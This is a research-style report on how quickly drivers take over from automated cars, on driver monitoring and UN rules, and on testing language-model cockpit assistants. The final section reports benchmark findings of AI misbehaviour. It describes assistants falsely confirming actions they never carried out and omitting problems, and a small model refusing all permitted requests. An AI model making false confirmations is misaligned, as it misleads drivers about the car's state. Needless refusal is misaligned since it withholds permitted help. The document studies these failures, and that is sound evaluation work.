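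The three methods give similar results for urgency and for handheld devices, both of which have large effects. Drivers holding something must find a place to put it down and then move their arms to the wheel, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this movement takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. The 0.29-second increase for a visual side task applies only when the driver's hands are free.

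The model's figure for a device is smaller partly because the model predicts the logarithm of the time, so each condition multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. The coefficient for a device is 0.231, which means a device multiplies the time by e^0.231, or 1.26. In the baseline condition, an urgent takeover, the device lengthens the time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. A takeover with low urgency takes 3.43 seconds without the device and about 0.9 seconds longer with it.

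The correlations can mislead. For example, requests with a sound went with slightly longer takeover times across studies, but in experiments that compared a sound with a purely visual signal, the sound shortened takeover times by 1.41 seconds. The correlation probably arises because researchers used sound more often in studies of Level 3 and above, where drivers also tended to have longer time budgets and a side task. The 1.41-second figure and the figure for traffic each come from five or fewer studies, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

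Drivers may be slowest to take over in moderate traffic. McDonald and colleagues describe an analysis by Gold and colleagues in which takeover times peaked at about 16 vehicles per kilometre. Gold and colleagues suggest that drivers see at once that they can change lanes on an empty road and that they must brake on a crowded one, but hesitate in between. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (2026), a simulator study with 51 drivers, compares only 10 and 30 vehicles per kilometre, so it cannot detect a peak between those densities.

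Older drivers were not consistently slower to take over, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. This is surprising because simple reactions slow with age. Older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in a side task.

### Why drivers with more time take longer

Takeover time depends on drivers' motivation as well as their ability, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues take from Summala's work on braking in ordinary driving. In one experiment they cite, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds. The second group could have reacted faster but had no reason to. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before they take the wheel.

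McDonald and colleagues estimate that takeover time rises by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second of budget. At that rate, drivers given 10 more seconds would take over 2.7 seconds later on average and have 7.3 more seconds left afterward. Gold and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in an experiment. Drivers with a five-second budget took over after 2.10 seconds, which left 2.90 seconds to avoid the obstacle, while those with seven seconds took over after 2.89 and had 4.11 left.

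Drivers also generally drive better with the extra time. When they have less time, they brake and steer more sharply, come closer to a collision and crash more often. A carmaker that aimed only to reduce its average takeover time could use a more alarming sound, but drivers might then skip their mirror checks. Zhang and colleagues argue that a low average should not necessarily be a design target, and that engineers should develop longer-range sensors to give drivers enough time.

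Researchers can measure ability alone by telling drivers to respond as fast as possible, but drivers may then skip checks they would make on the road. A more useful test would give them a realistic amount of time to take over, and record where they looked before acting and how much safety margin they had left.

### The slowest drivers

Most drivers take over fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so the average time can be well within the time budget even when some drivers miss it. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this long tail of slow responses.

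Suppose for illustration that takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The bell curve of the logarithms then has this standard deviation (σ) and mean (μ):

σ = √ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3)²) = 0.472

μ = ln(3) − σ² ÷ 2 = 0.987

On a log scale, seven seconds is (ln 7 − 0.987) ÷ 0.472 = 2.03 standard deviations above the median, so about 2% of drivers take longer. The 99th percentile is e^(0.987 + 2.33 × 0.472), or about 8.1 seconds. If the times themselves followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, only 0.4% would exceed seven seconds.

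Now suppose that the drivers are holding a device, which raises the mean to 4.3 seconds. Average times and their standard deviations tend to rise together, so the example keeps the standard deviation at half the mean:

| Illustrative result | Mean 3 s | Mean 4.3 s, with a device |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than 5 s | 9% | 29% |
| Slower than 7 s | 2% | 10% |
| Slower than 10 s | 0.3% | 2% |
| 99th percentile | 8.1 s | 11.5 s |

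Raising the average takeover time by 1.3 seconds makes drivers about five times as likely to miss a seven-second time budget. Some drivers who respond within that time would also be in danger, since someone who first brakes after 6.5 seconds has only half a second left.

Real results could be better or worse than this. Drivers with only seven seconds would probably hurry, which would shorten the slowest response times. But researchers often leave people who never respond out of the average. If 18 of 20 drivers take over after an average of three seconds and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, the published average may still be three seconds.

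Small experiments can also miss slow drivers. If 2% of drivers need more than seven seconds to take over, a study with 20 people has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to estimate crash risk or to set a safe time budget. They want researchers to publish every individual takeover time so that others can study the long ones.

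### How much time is enough?

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out how long a budget should be. They divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time the driver has left to deal with the situation after the first input. Liang and colleagues used 10 studies that recommended a budget and reported takeover times. They calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds.

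Recommendations for how much time to give drivers to take over depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers chose to test. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies with recommended budgets, which range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. Finding that seven seconds is better than four does not show that seven is enough.

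Few of these experiments tested a wide range of time budgets. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. In another study, older people said they preferred 45 seconds to 15. A driver who sees nothing wrong may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that results improve as the budget grows and then slowly worsen, but they based this curve on the literature and have not measured it.

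They would like cars to adapt the time budget to the driver. If a camera detected Anna holding a tablet, the car could allow her four seconds to respond instead of two and a half, add a buffer, and ask her to take over earlier. This could work for a motorway exit, but not for a load that falls from a lorry just ahead, because the car cannot ask her to take over before it detects the problem. A car that predicted takeover times from averages would also give too little time to drivers who respond slowly.

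### The transition period in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the international rule for approving automated lane keeping systems, a kind of Level 3 system. These systems may drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". The system issues one for planned events, such as an exit, and for unplanned events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.

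If the driver does not take over, the car must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean stopping. As first adopted, the regulation required the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a later amendment, *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), lists changes to terminology and lane changes but none to this waiting period.

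An "emergency manoeuvre" is a separate response for when a collision is imminent and moderate braking cannot prevent it. The car can start one without waiting for the driver.

Ten seconds is longer than the seven that researchers most often test, and in the illustrative example only 0.3% of drivers with empty hands would need more than ten. In a typical simulator study, a driver who does nothing for seven seconds hits the obstacle, whereas the regulation requires the system to keep managing the situation after ten seconds. A driver who looks up after 12 seconds should therefore find the car already reducing the risk. A tester would need to check whether that driver understands what the car is doing and can take over safely while it slows down.

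The regulation also does not guarantee 10 seconds' warning of every hazard. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in that time, and its sensors may not detect a fallen load from that distance. The car may then have to demand that the driver take over and make an emergency manoeuvre at almost the same time.

The car must also suspend any activity on its built-in displays as soon as it demands that the driver take over. If Anna is watching a film on the dashboard, the film stops, but a game on her own tablet continues. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning tasks with handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display could be safer.

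GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a proposed exemption from this regulation for lane keeping systems already approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

### Practice, expectation and assigned tasks

Drivers respond about a second faster the second time they take over in an experiment. This matters because 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis tested the same people under more than one condition. *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, for example, describes a simulator study in which 18 drivers each experienced six combinations of road and side task.

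Suppose a driver takes four seconds on the first of six takeovers and three seconds on each of the others. The average is 3.17 seconds, almost a second less than the driver needed when the situation was new. Varying the order of the conditions makes comparisons between them fairer, but the overall average still includes the effect of practice. The first takeover is the best guide to how a new owner would respond, though later ones may be better for an experienced owner.

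Expecting a request has a smaller effect. Drivers who could anticipate one from its regular timing, or from traffic or weather, responded about half a second faster. Everyone in a takeover study has some warning, because they know they are in a driving experiment. An owner whose car has not made a request for weeks may be much less prepared.

Researchers usually assign drivers a side task. In the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and predicting drivers takeover readiness and supporting takeover transitions*, 32 drivers played Tetris to take their eyes and hands away from driving. In other studies, drivers searched for symbols on a screen or remembered a series of items. Assigning the task lets researchers know that every driver is occupied and compare one task with another.

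On the road, drivers choose their own activities and decide when to stop them. Anna might put her tablet down when traffic gets heavier and so take over faster than in the experiment. Or she might ignore the first chime to finish a message to her employer, though she would readily abandon a researcher's game. A few studies have let drivers choose their own activity. This makes drivers harder to compare, because the most cautious people may also choose the least absorbing tasks, but it shows whether they stop in time.

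### Studies on real roads

Researchers have few owners of Level 3 (eyes-off) cars to study, so most on-road experiments use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person drives the car. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was discontinuing its eyes-off system in the 7 Series that year and that Mercedes-Benz would probably drop its own from two models. BMW's head of development said there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable.

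*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) summarises several takeover studies. In one, drivers took over faster on the road than in simulators, and in two others they got faster over repeated rides. The improvement with practice therefore seems to carry over to real traffic, even if the exact times from simulators do not.

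Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran their experiment in Dutch traffic jams. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. They could activate the simulated system at up to 60 km/h and took over by pressing two buttons. They received 54 non-urgent requests and 34 urgent ones, and said aloud what they were thinking.

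A language model sorted the assessors' comments into themes, and a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings. When the assessors heard a request to take over, they looked in their mirrors and searched for its cause. Several were puzzled when they saw no danger. One said, "I was surprised", and wondered whether the system had reacted to a motorcyclist. The experiment may have exaggerated this confusion, because the researchers could issue some requests at random. But a real car can also request a takeover because of something the driver cannot see, such as a faulty sensor, and the driver then has to work out whether there is a hazard to avoid.

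The assessors also took control 43 times without a request, often because the system was leaving a large gap or holding up other traffic. A study that timed only responses to requests would have missed these overrides.

The assessors mostly kept supervising the road, although the system did not require it. They test other people's driving for a living, and some said that ordinary drivers would probably be less attentive. Talking about the traffic may also have helped keep them alert. The researchers did not report takeover times, and could not have measured takeover quality because the hidden driver kept steering after the assessors pressed the buttons.

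## Do eyes on the road and hands on the wheel show that a driver is ready to act?

Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel don't show that a driver is ready to act, although a driver who is looking elsewhere is clearly less ready. In the best-known experiments on this question, 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it, and some of them were holding the wheel. Almost all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with it.

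The question matters most at Level 2, where the driver may have to notice a problem without a warning. The car therefore tries to make sure the driver is paying attention before a problem occurs.

### What the car observes and what it infers

Driver monitoring software uses gaze, head position and hands to estimate whether a driver is attentive. Carmakers and regulators then infer that an attentive driver could step in, but this inference is much weaker than the first. Anna may be watching the road with both hands resting on the wheel as she approaches the bend after the roadworks. The monitoring system would detect no problem, even though she mistakenly believes the car is still steering.

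Under Regulation 171, a driver is disengaged when the system judges that they cannot currently perceive, plan or decide safely and intervene. But the regulation has carmakers assess this from hands, gaze and head position, and UNECE acknowledges that these signs cannot directly reveal "cognitive disengagement".

The regulation's original text sets these time limits for warnings at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from the moment the driver looks away or lets go:

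| Latest response by the car | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Instruction to resume unassisted control | 13 s | Not specified |
| Start of an automatic stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in the five seconds before the first warning that the driver's eyes are off the road. Carmakers may warn drivers sooner.

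The monitoring system counts looking at the dashboard as looking away from the road, and would do so even if Anna were studying the grey icon to work out whether lane centring was on. This is sensible, because she can't see the road while she does it, but the system takes no account of whether she knows which functions are active.

### Crashing into an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers used highly reliable but imperfect assistance for about 30 minutes, and then the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. All 21 crashes happened among the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later timed these 76 drivers' reactions from video in *Driver conflict response during supervised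 automation*.

These 76 people followed a robot-controlled car round a track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. The researchers simulated the assistance with the help of a safety driver in the back seat. They had told participants to supervise at all times, given them examples of things the system could not handle, including objects in the lane, and explained that they could steer or brake whenever they wanted. Sixteen participants got this in written instructions, and the other 60 got more detailed classroom training.

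During the drive, a researcher watched each participant's eyes on a screen and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

The obstacle first came into view as the car passed over a crest, about 11 seconds and 206 metres away. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved aside when it was about three seconds away. The participant's car did not brake or give a warning. (The stationary car was a balloon.)

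The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended. All but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last two seconds. A monitoring system that judged readiness from those two seconds would have passed 75 drivers, but at least 20 of them (27%) crashed, compared with 28% of the whole group. Their gaze at that point was therefore almost no help in predicting who would crash.

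Of the 21 drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never started to steer, and a third never put their hands on the wheel. The other 55 drivers all had their hands on the wheel and had started steering at least a second before they reached the obstacle.

### Why the drivers waited

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards they had expected it to, despite the instructions, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act.

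The timing of drivers' reactions supports this explanation. After the event, participants rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle it, and Pipkorn and colleagues compared those with high and low ratings:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | 46 | 26 |
| First sign of surprise (median time before the obstacle) | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Start of steering (median time before the obstacle) | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |
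| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups reacted with surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust group steered 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the two groups made different predictions from the same view. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle appears to grow, slowly at first and then very fast. Drivers who expect to brake themselves respond early in this growth, while those who expect the car to brake wait longer because they think the growth is about to stop. The researchers cite an earlier study in which adaptive cruise control failed without alerting drivers, and its users braked later than people using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake.

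However, the trust ratings are weak evidence that trust caused the crashes. Drivers who have just hit something may say they trusted the car as a way to explain the crash. Trust also cannot be the whole explanation, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Those 25 tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, although the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

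The setting may also have encouraged participants to wait. They knew they were in a study, with a researcher in the car, and may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything. All 76 drove with assistance, so the figures do not show how many would have hit the obstacle without it.

### Does holding the wheel help?

Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed (30%), as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). Holding the wheel therefore does not reliably prevent this kind of crash. But the groups were small, so the rule could still have a worthwhile benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 17 percentage points lower with the rule to 25 points higher.

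Reaction times are more informative than the crash counts. In the third experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel started steering a median of 1.31 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.58 seconds for the others. The drivers required to hold the wheel therefore reacted later, though the difference was not significant. Holding the wheel saves the time it takes to reach for it, but these drivers were late mainly because they were slow to decide that they had to act.

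Keeping hands on the wheel may matter more when the steering fails. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. With this rule, more drivers intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel may feel a wrong movement and correct it by reflex, but can't feel that the car has failed to detect an object such as a garbage bag.

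In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people used a Level 2 system that reached its limit in a curve, and all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to get their hands back on the wheel. Anna's bend is more like this curve than like the Swedish track, so having her hands on the wheel would probably help her.

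The same study also included a failure in which the car braked hard for no reason, and 25 of the 32 people failed to override it with the accelerator. Sixteen of the 32 had received the kind of information found in a real owner's manual, so at least nine of them failed. Monitoring people's gaze and hands would not have shown whether they could override the braking.

### What happens when training raises expectations

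The Swedish drivers all received accurate warnings about the system's limits. In another study, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute deliberately misled some drivers. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes how 96 people drove a car whose steering assistance the researchers could make better or worse. At the high setting, the car kept to the centre of the lane and handled most curves, while at the low setting it wandered between the lane markings and needed help with curves.

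Half of the drivers learned from a video and a talk that they would probably need to intervene, while the other half learned that they might need to in rare circumstances. Within each half, some drivers got the car that matched the description and others got the other car. They drove it on public roads for about 45 minutes, then on a test track at 40 mph (64 km/h), where they sometimes texted or watched a video.

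On the seventh of 12 track runs, a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed second steering wheel to steer the car over the lane marking for half of the drivers. For the other half, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a vehicle that had slowed to 20 mph. Neither group received an alert.

On public roads, the odds of having hands off the wheel most of the time were 3.1 times as high among drivers with the more favourable training, whichever car they had. If 20% of the other drivers had their hands off most of the time, this odds ratio would imply about 44% of those with the more favourable training did, making them about 2.2 times as likely to do it. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.3.

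Neither the training nor the car's real ability had a significant effect on how quickly drivers resolved the surprise event. Thirteen of the 96 drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. Several drivers who met the slow vehicle watched it without braking and explained that they wanted to "see what the car would do".

Victor and colleagues found the same waiting in Sweden, but there the car could not detect the obstacle, and drivers who waited too long hit it. In Virginia, drivers who waited came to no harm because the adaptive cruise control could slow the car for the vehicle ahead. A camera pointed at the drivers' faces would have recorded much the same thing in both places.

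The two studies also agree that keeping hands on the wheel does not guarantee a quick response. They differ on whether drivers' expectations affect how quickly they respond. In Sweden, drivers who expected the car to act steered later, while in Virginia the more favourable training changed where people put their hands but not how fast they responded. One reason may be that the Virginia researchers compared drivers by what they had been told, whereas Pipkorn and colleagues compared them by what they said they had believed. By the time of the surprise, the Virginia drivers had also spent more than 45 minutes finding out what the car could do.

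After drivers experienced an unexpected failure, the odds that their hands would be off the wheel most of the time fell by half, and they spent slightly less time looking away from the road. Their trust ratings did not change significantly. Russell and colleagues had only one four-hour session with each driver, so they could not tell how long the extra caution would last.

### The case for monitoring

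Monitoring is still useful because a driver who is reading a message cannot respond to a silent failure, and reminders can shorten long glances away from the road. In some of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA reviewed, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and a driver who was looking might have avoided the crash.

Monitoring also runs on every journey, so a car can check its driver's eyes and hands for years, including late at night and on roads the driver finds boring. A user test might surprise each driver only once, during a single afternoon.

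Driver monitoring works better if it covers both eyes and hands. On the Virginia test track, drivers were more likely to have a hand on the wheel while texting or watching a video than when they had no other task. A sensor in the wheel would have rated the drivers who were texting as more engaged than those who were only watching the road.

A long record of a driver's behaviour may be more useful than a single moment. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis by Tivesten and others of the half-hour before the obstacle appeared in the Swedish study. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead too little, stared at it too fixedly or responded slowly to reminders. The first pattern was the most common, and 70% of the drivers who crashed showed it.

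To judge how well this pattern would work as a warning, a carmaker would also need to know how many of the safe drivers showed it. If, for example, 16 of the 55 did, the system would flag about 15 drivers who went on to crash and 16 who did not, and it would miss six crashes. That would be a useful reason to send the flagged drivers an extra reminder, but a poor basis for declaring the rest ready.

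Drivers also have to understand the reminders. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* (Schömig, Kremer and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator test for this, developed by a German traffic research institute and BMW. The tester counts how many people understand each warning, including what will happen if they ignore it, and respond appropriately. The procedure does not cover how drivers respond to system errors, so a driver who puts both hands back on the wheel when asked could pass and still wait for the car to brake for a garbage bag.

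### Hands-free driving

Carmakers increasingly want to let drivers take their hands off the wheel at Level 2, with a camera checking that they are watching the road. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that would allow this on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that people are bad at supervising for long periods, that they pay less attention as the system improves, and that they can look towards the road without concentrating on driving.

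The Swedish results strongly support ETSC's point about gaze. They give less support to requiring hands on the wheel as a solution, because drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not have to. Steering failures, like those in the lane-drift and curve studies, are a better argument for keeping hands on the wheel.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion about gaze. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drove through a town at 30 mph, twice manually and twice with hands-off assistance, and met a possible hazard about once a minute. The researchers told the drivers that the system could not detect or respond to any hazard.

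For five of the six types of event, drivers looked at the hazard about equally early with and without assistance. In the sixth, they looked earlier with assistance, but Lee and colleagues suspect that this was a chance result. When the hazard was real, however, drivers with assistance acted later:

| Hazard | First action, manual driving | First action, hands-off assistance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
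| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres during a one-second delay. This experiment includes a comparison with unaided driving, which the study of 76 Swedish drivers could not provide. Eye tracking alone would not have shown the difference.

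Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the delay. Drivers may have waited for the car to respond, although they knew it could not, or they may have needed extra time to get their hands to the wheel. The experiment had no group that used assistance with their hands on the wheel, so it can't separate the two. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hussain, Large and Harvey in which drivers reacted to silent failures faster with their hands on the wheel than off it, which suggests that moving the hands to the wheel accounts for at least part of the delay.

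Crash reports are harder to interpret. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma's self-driving kit after a string of crashes* reports a federal investigation into a "hands-free" device that owners have added to more than 30,000 older cars. The article links the device to five incidents in which three people died. Investigators would need to know what the drivers were doing, and how far all the cars with the device had travelled, before they could blame hands-free driving or compare its risk with that of other systems.

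A researcher could settle more of this question by comparing drivers who have hands-on assistance, hands-off assistance or no assistance. In each group, some drivers would meet an undetected obstacle and others would lose steering without warning, so that nobody would be expecting a second surprise. The researcher would record where drivers looked and where their hands were up to the event, when they first acted and whether that was soon enough. If hands-on drivers did better only when the steering failed, a rule requiring hands on the wheel would be worth having, but it would not stop drivers from waiting for the car to respond to an obstacle.

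Another approach is to have the person drive and the automation serve as a backup, so the driver no longer has to supervise. Researchers including de Winter tested this at Delft University of Technology with 91 people in a simulator. The automation stepped in when an eye tracker detected distraction. The car didn't announce when the backup was on, so that drivers would not come to rely on it. The eye tracker only has to detect distraction, which is much easier than establishing that an attentive driver is ready to act.

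## How should AI cockpit assistants be tested?

An assistant built on a language model needs separate tests of the model and of its users. Researchers can test whether the model handles requests correctly without anyone in the car. User tests should show whether drivers can tell what the assistant has done and correct its mistakes. Detailed benchmarks exist for the models, but recent studies of drivers have mostly measured distraction and opinions.

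### From speech to action

Suppose Anna says, "It's stuffy, put the air conditioning on." In a typical assistant, this happens next:

1. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text. (Some newer models take in sound directly.)
2. The language model receives the text, the conversation so far, the carmaker's rules and a list of tools. Each tool is a small program that reads something from the car, such as the window positions, or changes something.
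3. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the setting to apply.
4. The car's software carries out the call and returns the result to the model.
5. The model makes more calls if necessary, then writes a reply for a synthetic voice to read out.

The carmaker's rules may require changes that Anna didn't ask for. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) gives the example of a rule that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window more than 20% open. If Anna's window is 25% open and her passenger's is fully open, the assistant has to close both.

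The model writes its reply separately from its tool calls, so it can write "I've closed the windows" when the windows are still open.

### What assistants can control in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their assistants, and BMW has announced a language model for its own, according to *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In June, Google began putting its Gemini assistant into cars that run its Android Automotive software, according to *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (Ubergizmo, 2026). General Motors also began rolling out Gemini this year and planned to add its own assistant by the end of the year, according to *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant* (Walford, 2026).

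Voice assistants typically control navigation, music, climate and other cabin features. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) notes that the animated characters in NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI cars also deal mostly with infotainment, but expects such characters to move into driving functions soon. Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026) have already tried this in *ELI*, where 28 people in a simulator compared ordinary takeover requests with an assistant that discusses the takeover with the driver.

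The assistant is usually separate from the driving system. If Anna asks why the car has just braked, a simple assistant can only infer the reason from the car's behaviour, as a passenger might, but it answers in the car's voice. A better-connected assistant could use explanations from the driving system. Hardin points out that nobody has studied whether people in the car realise that the assistant and the driving system are separate. In one earlier experiment, trust did not differ significantly between a single agent and separate agents for driving and infotainment, but people could trust both arrangements equally without understanding either.

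### What the driver has to know

A tester can turn each thing a driver needs to know about an assistant into a task:

| What the driver has to know | Task | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Predict the result of a request, including some that it cannot carry out | Correct predictions, with possible and impossible requests scored separately |
| Whether it has acted or only said so | Detect false confirmations among true ones | Hits, false alarms and time taken to notice |
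| How sure it is | Decide which answers to check | Whether drivers check wrong answers more often than right ones |
| What it remembers | Say which personal details it will use on the next trip, then delete one | Correct answers, and whether the detail is gone |
| How to stop or undo an action | Correct a misheard command, and reverse a change while driving | Time, number of attempts, final settings and quality of driving |

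Without the true confirmations, the best score would go to a driver who disbelieved everything and kept checking the dashboard even when things had gone to plan.

What an assistant remembers is becoming harder for drivers to predict. In *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, Bonifacic (2026) reports that Google is bringing a feature called Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, its system for using a phone through the car's screen, and will later add it to cars with Google software built in. The feature uses a person's data from other Google services. The assistant could therefore mention an appointment that Anna had never discussed in the car, so a test of memory should also check whether drivers know where the assistant got its information.

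### CAR-bench

The most relevant model benchmark is *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), by two researchers at BMW and one at Augsburg University. It places the assistant in a simulated car with 58 tools and 19 rules, such as a ban on using high beam and fog lights together. A second language model plays the user, following a hidden script and exchanging text messages with the assistant.

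The benchmark has 240 tasks. In 100 ordinary tasks, the assistant has everything it needs to fulfil the request. In another 90, the researchers have removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data, and the assistant passes only if it says it cannot do what the user wants. The other 50 are ambiguous. For example, if the user asks for a route to Paris and there are several, the assistant should first check for a stored preference, such as "always the fastest", and ask the user only if it can't find one. It fails if it guesses wrongly or asks an unnecessary question.

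Kirmayr and colleagues ran every task three times. Their main score, Pass^3, is the percentage of tasks that the model completed correctly all three times. These are the scores for four of the models:

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Missing capability | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |

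A second score, Pass@3, counts tasks that the model completed at least once. GPT-5 scored 68% on the 50 ambiguous tasks. It therefore succeeded every time on 18, sometimes on 16 and never on 16. Drivers could learn to avoid requests that never work, but requests that work only sometimes are much harder to predict, even for drivers who know the assistant well.

On tasks with a missing capability, GPT-4.1 often reported success for an action it could not have carried out. These false confirmations accounted for about 40% of the failures the researchers analysed. GPT-5 made them less often. More often, it failed to mention a problem, such as being unable to make a required weather check.

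CAR-bench is a good test of how a model handles written requests, but its simulated user is a poor substitute for a driver. The simulated user has no accent, isn't driving in traffic and cannot see whether a window has moved. Its mistakes were the only cause of failure in 18 of the 240 tasks when the researchers ran GPT-5 five times. They found no significant differences between simulated users of different ages and levels of technical knowledge, but this shows only that the models coped with different styles of text. Real older drivers could still have more trouble than younger ones.

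### Later results and other benchmarks

Newer systems have done better on CAR-bench, but by less than their best figures suggest. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 a library of written guidance that a second AI agent had refined by comparing successful and failed attempts. Pass^3 rose from 59.9% to 94.5%, but the researchers had used the same tasks to develop the guidance. Their system, using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, later won a public competition with 70% on 30 hidden tasks (21 tasks), compared with 50% (15 tasks) for the organisers' baseline.

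Bouchekir and colleagues entered the same competition with a system that checks each draft reply before the user receives it. One check looks for a tool call matching each action reported in the draft. If the draft states that the windows are closed but no call has closed them, the model has to revise it. This is a sensible defence against false confirmations, but the system succeeded on every attempt at only 16 of the 30 tasks. It also took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, so at 100 km/h Anna would travel more than 500 metres before hearing the answer.

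An assistant may also understand a request and still be wrong to carry it out. Afroze and colleagues tested this with 202 written scenarios that specify who is speaking, what the car is doing and which tools are available. The model must choose one of seven responses: act, refuse, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave the action to the driver's own controls, respond to an emergency, or make no tool call because the car lacks the function. For example, when a driver at motorway speed says "Turn off lane assist", the correct response is to leave the action to the driver's own controls.

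The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose correctly in 89.1% of scenarios. It acted immediately in three of the 161 scenarios where it should not have. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, never made this error when given only general safety advice, but it also refused all 41 requests that it should have carried out. Testers have to count both kinds of mistake, as they do for drivers who override everything.

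The scenarios also assume that the car has heard the command correctly and knows who spoke, which may not be true in a real car. Hyundai's *Feature Overview of Voice Recognition and Text-to-Speech* states that the company's two-microphone system for detecting the wake-up word can't distinguish the rear seats from the front. Even if the model scores well, the car could therefore mistake a child in the back for the driver.

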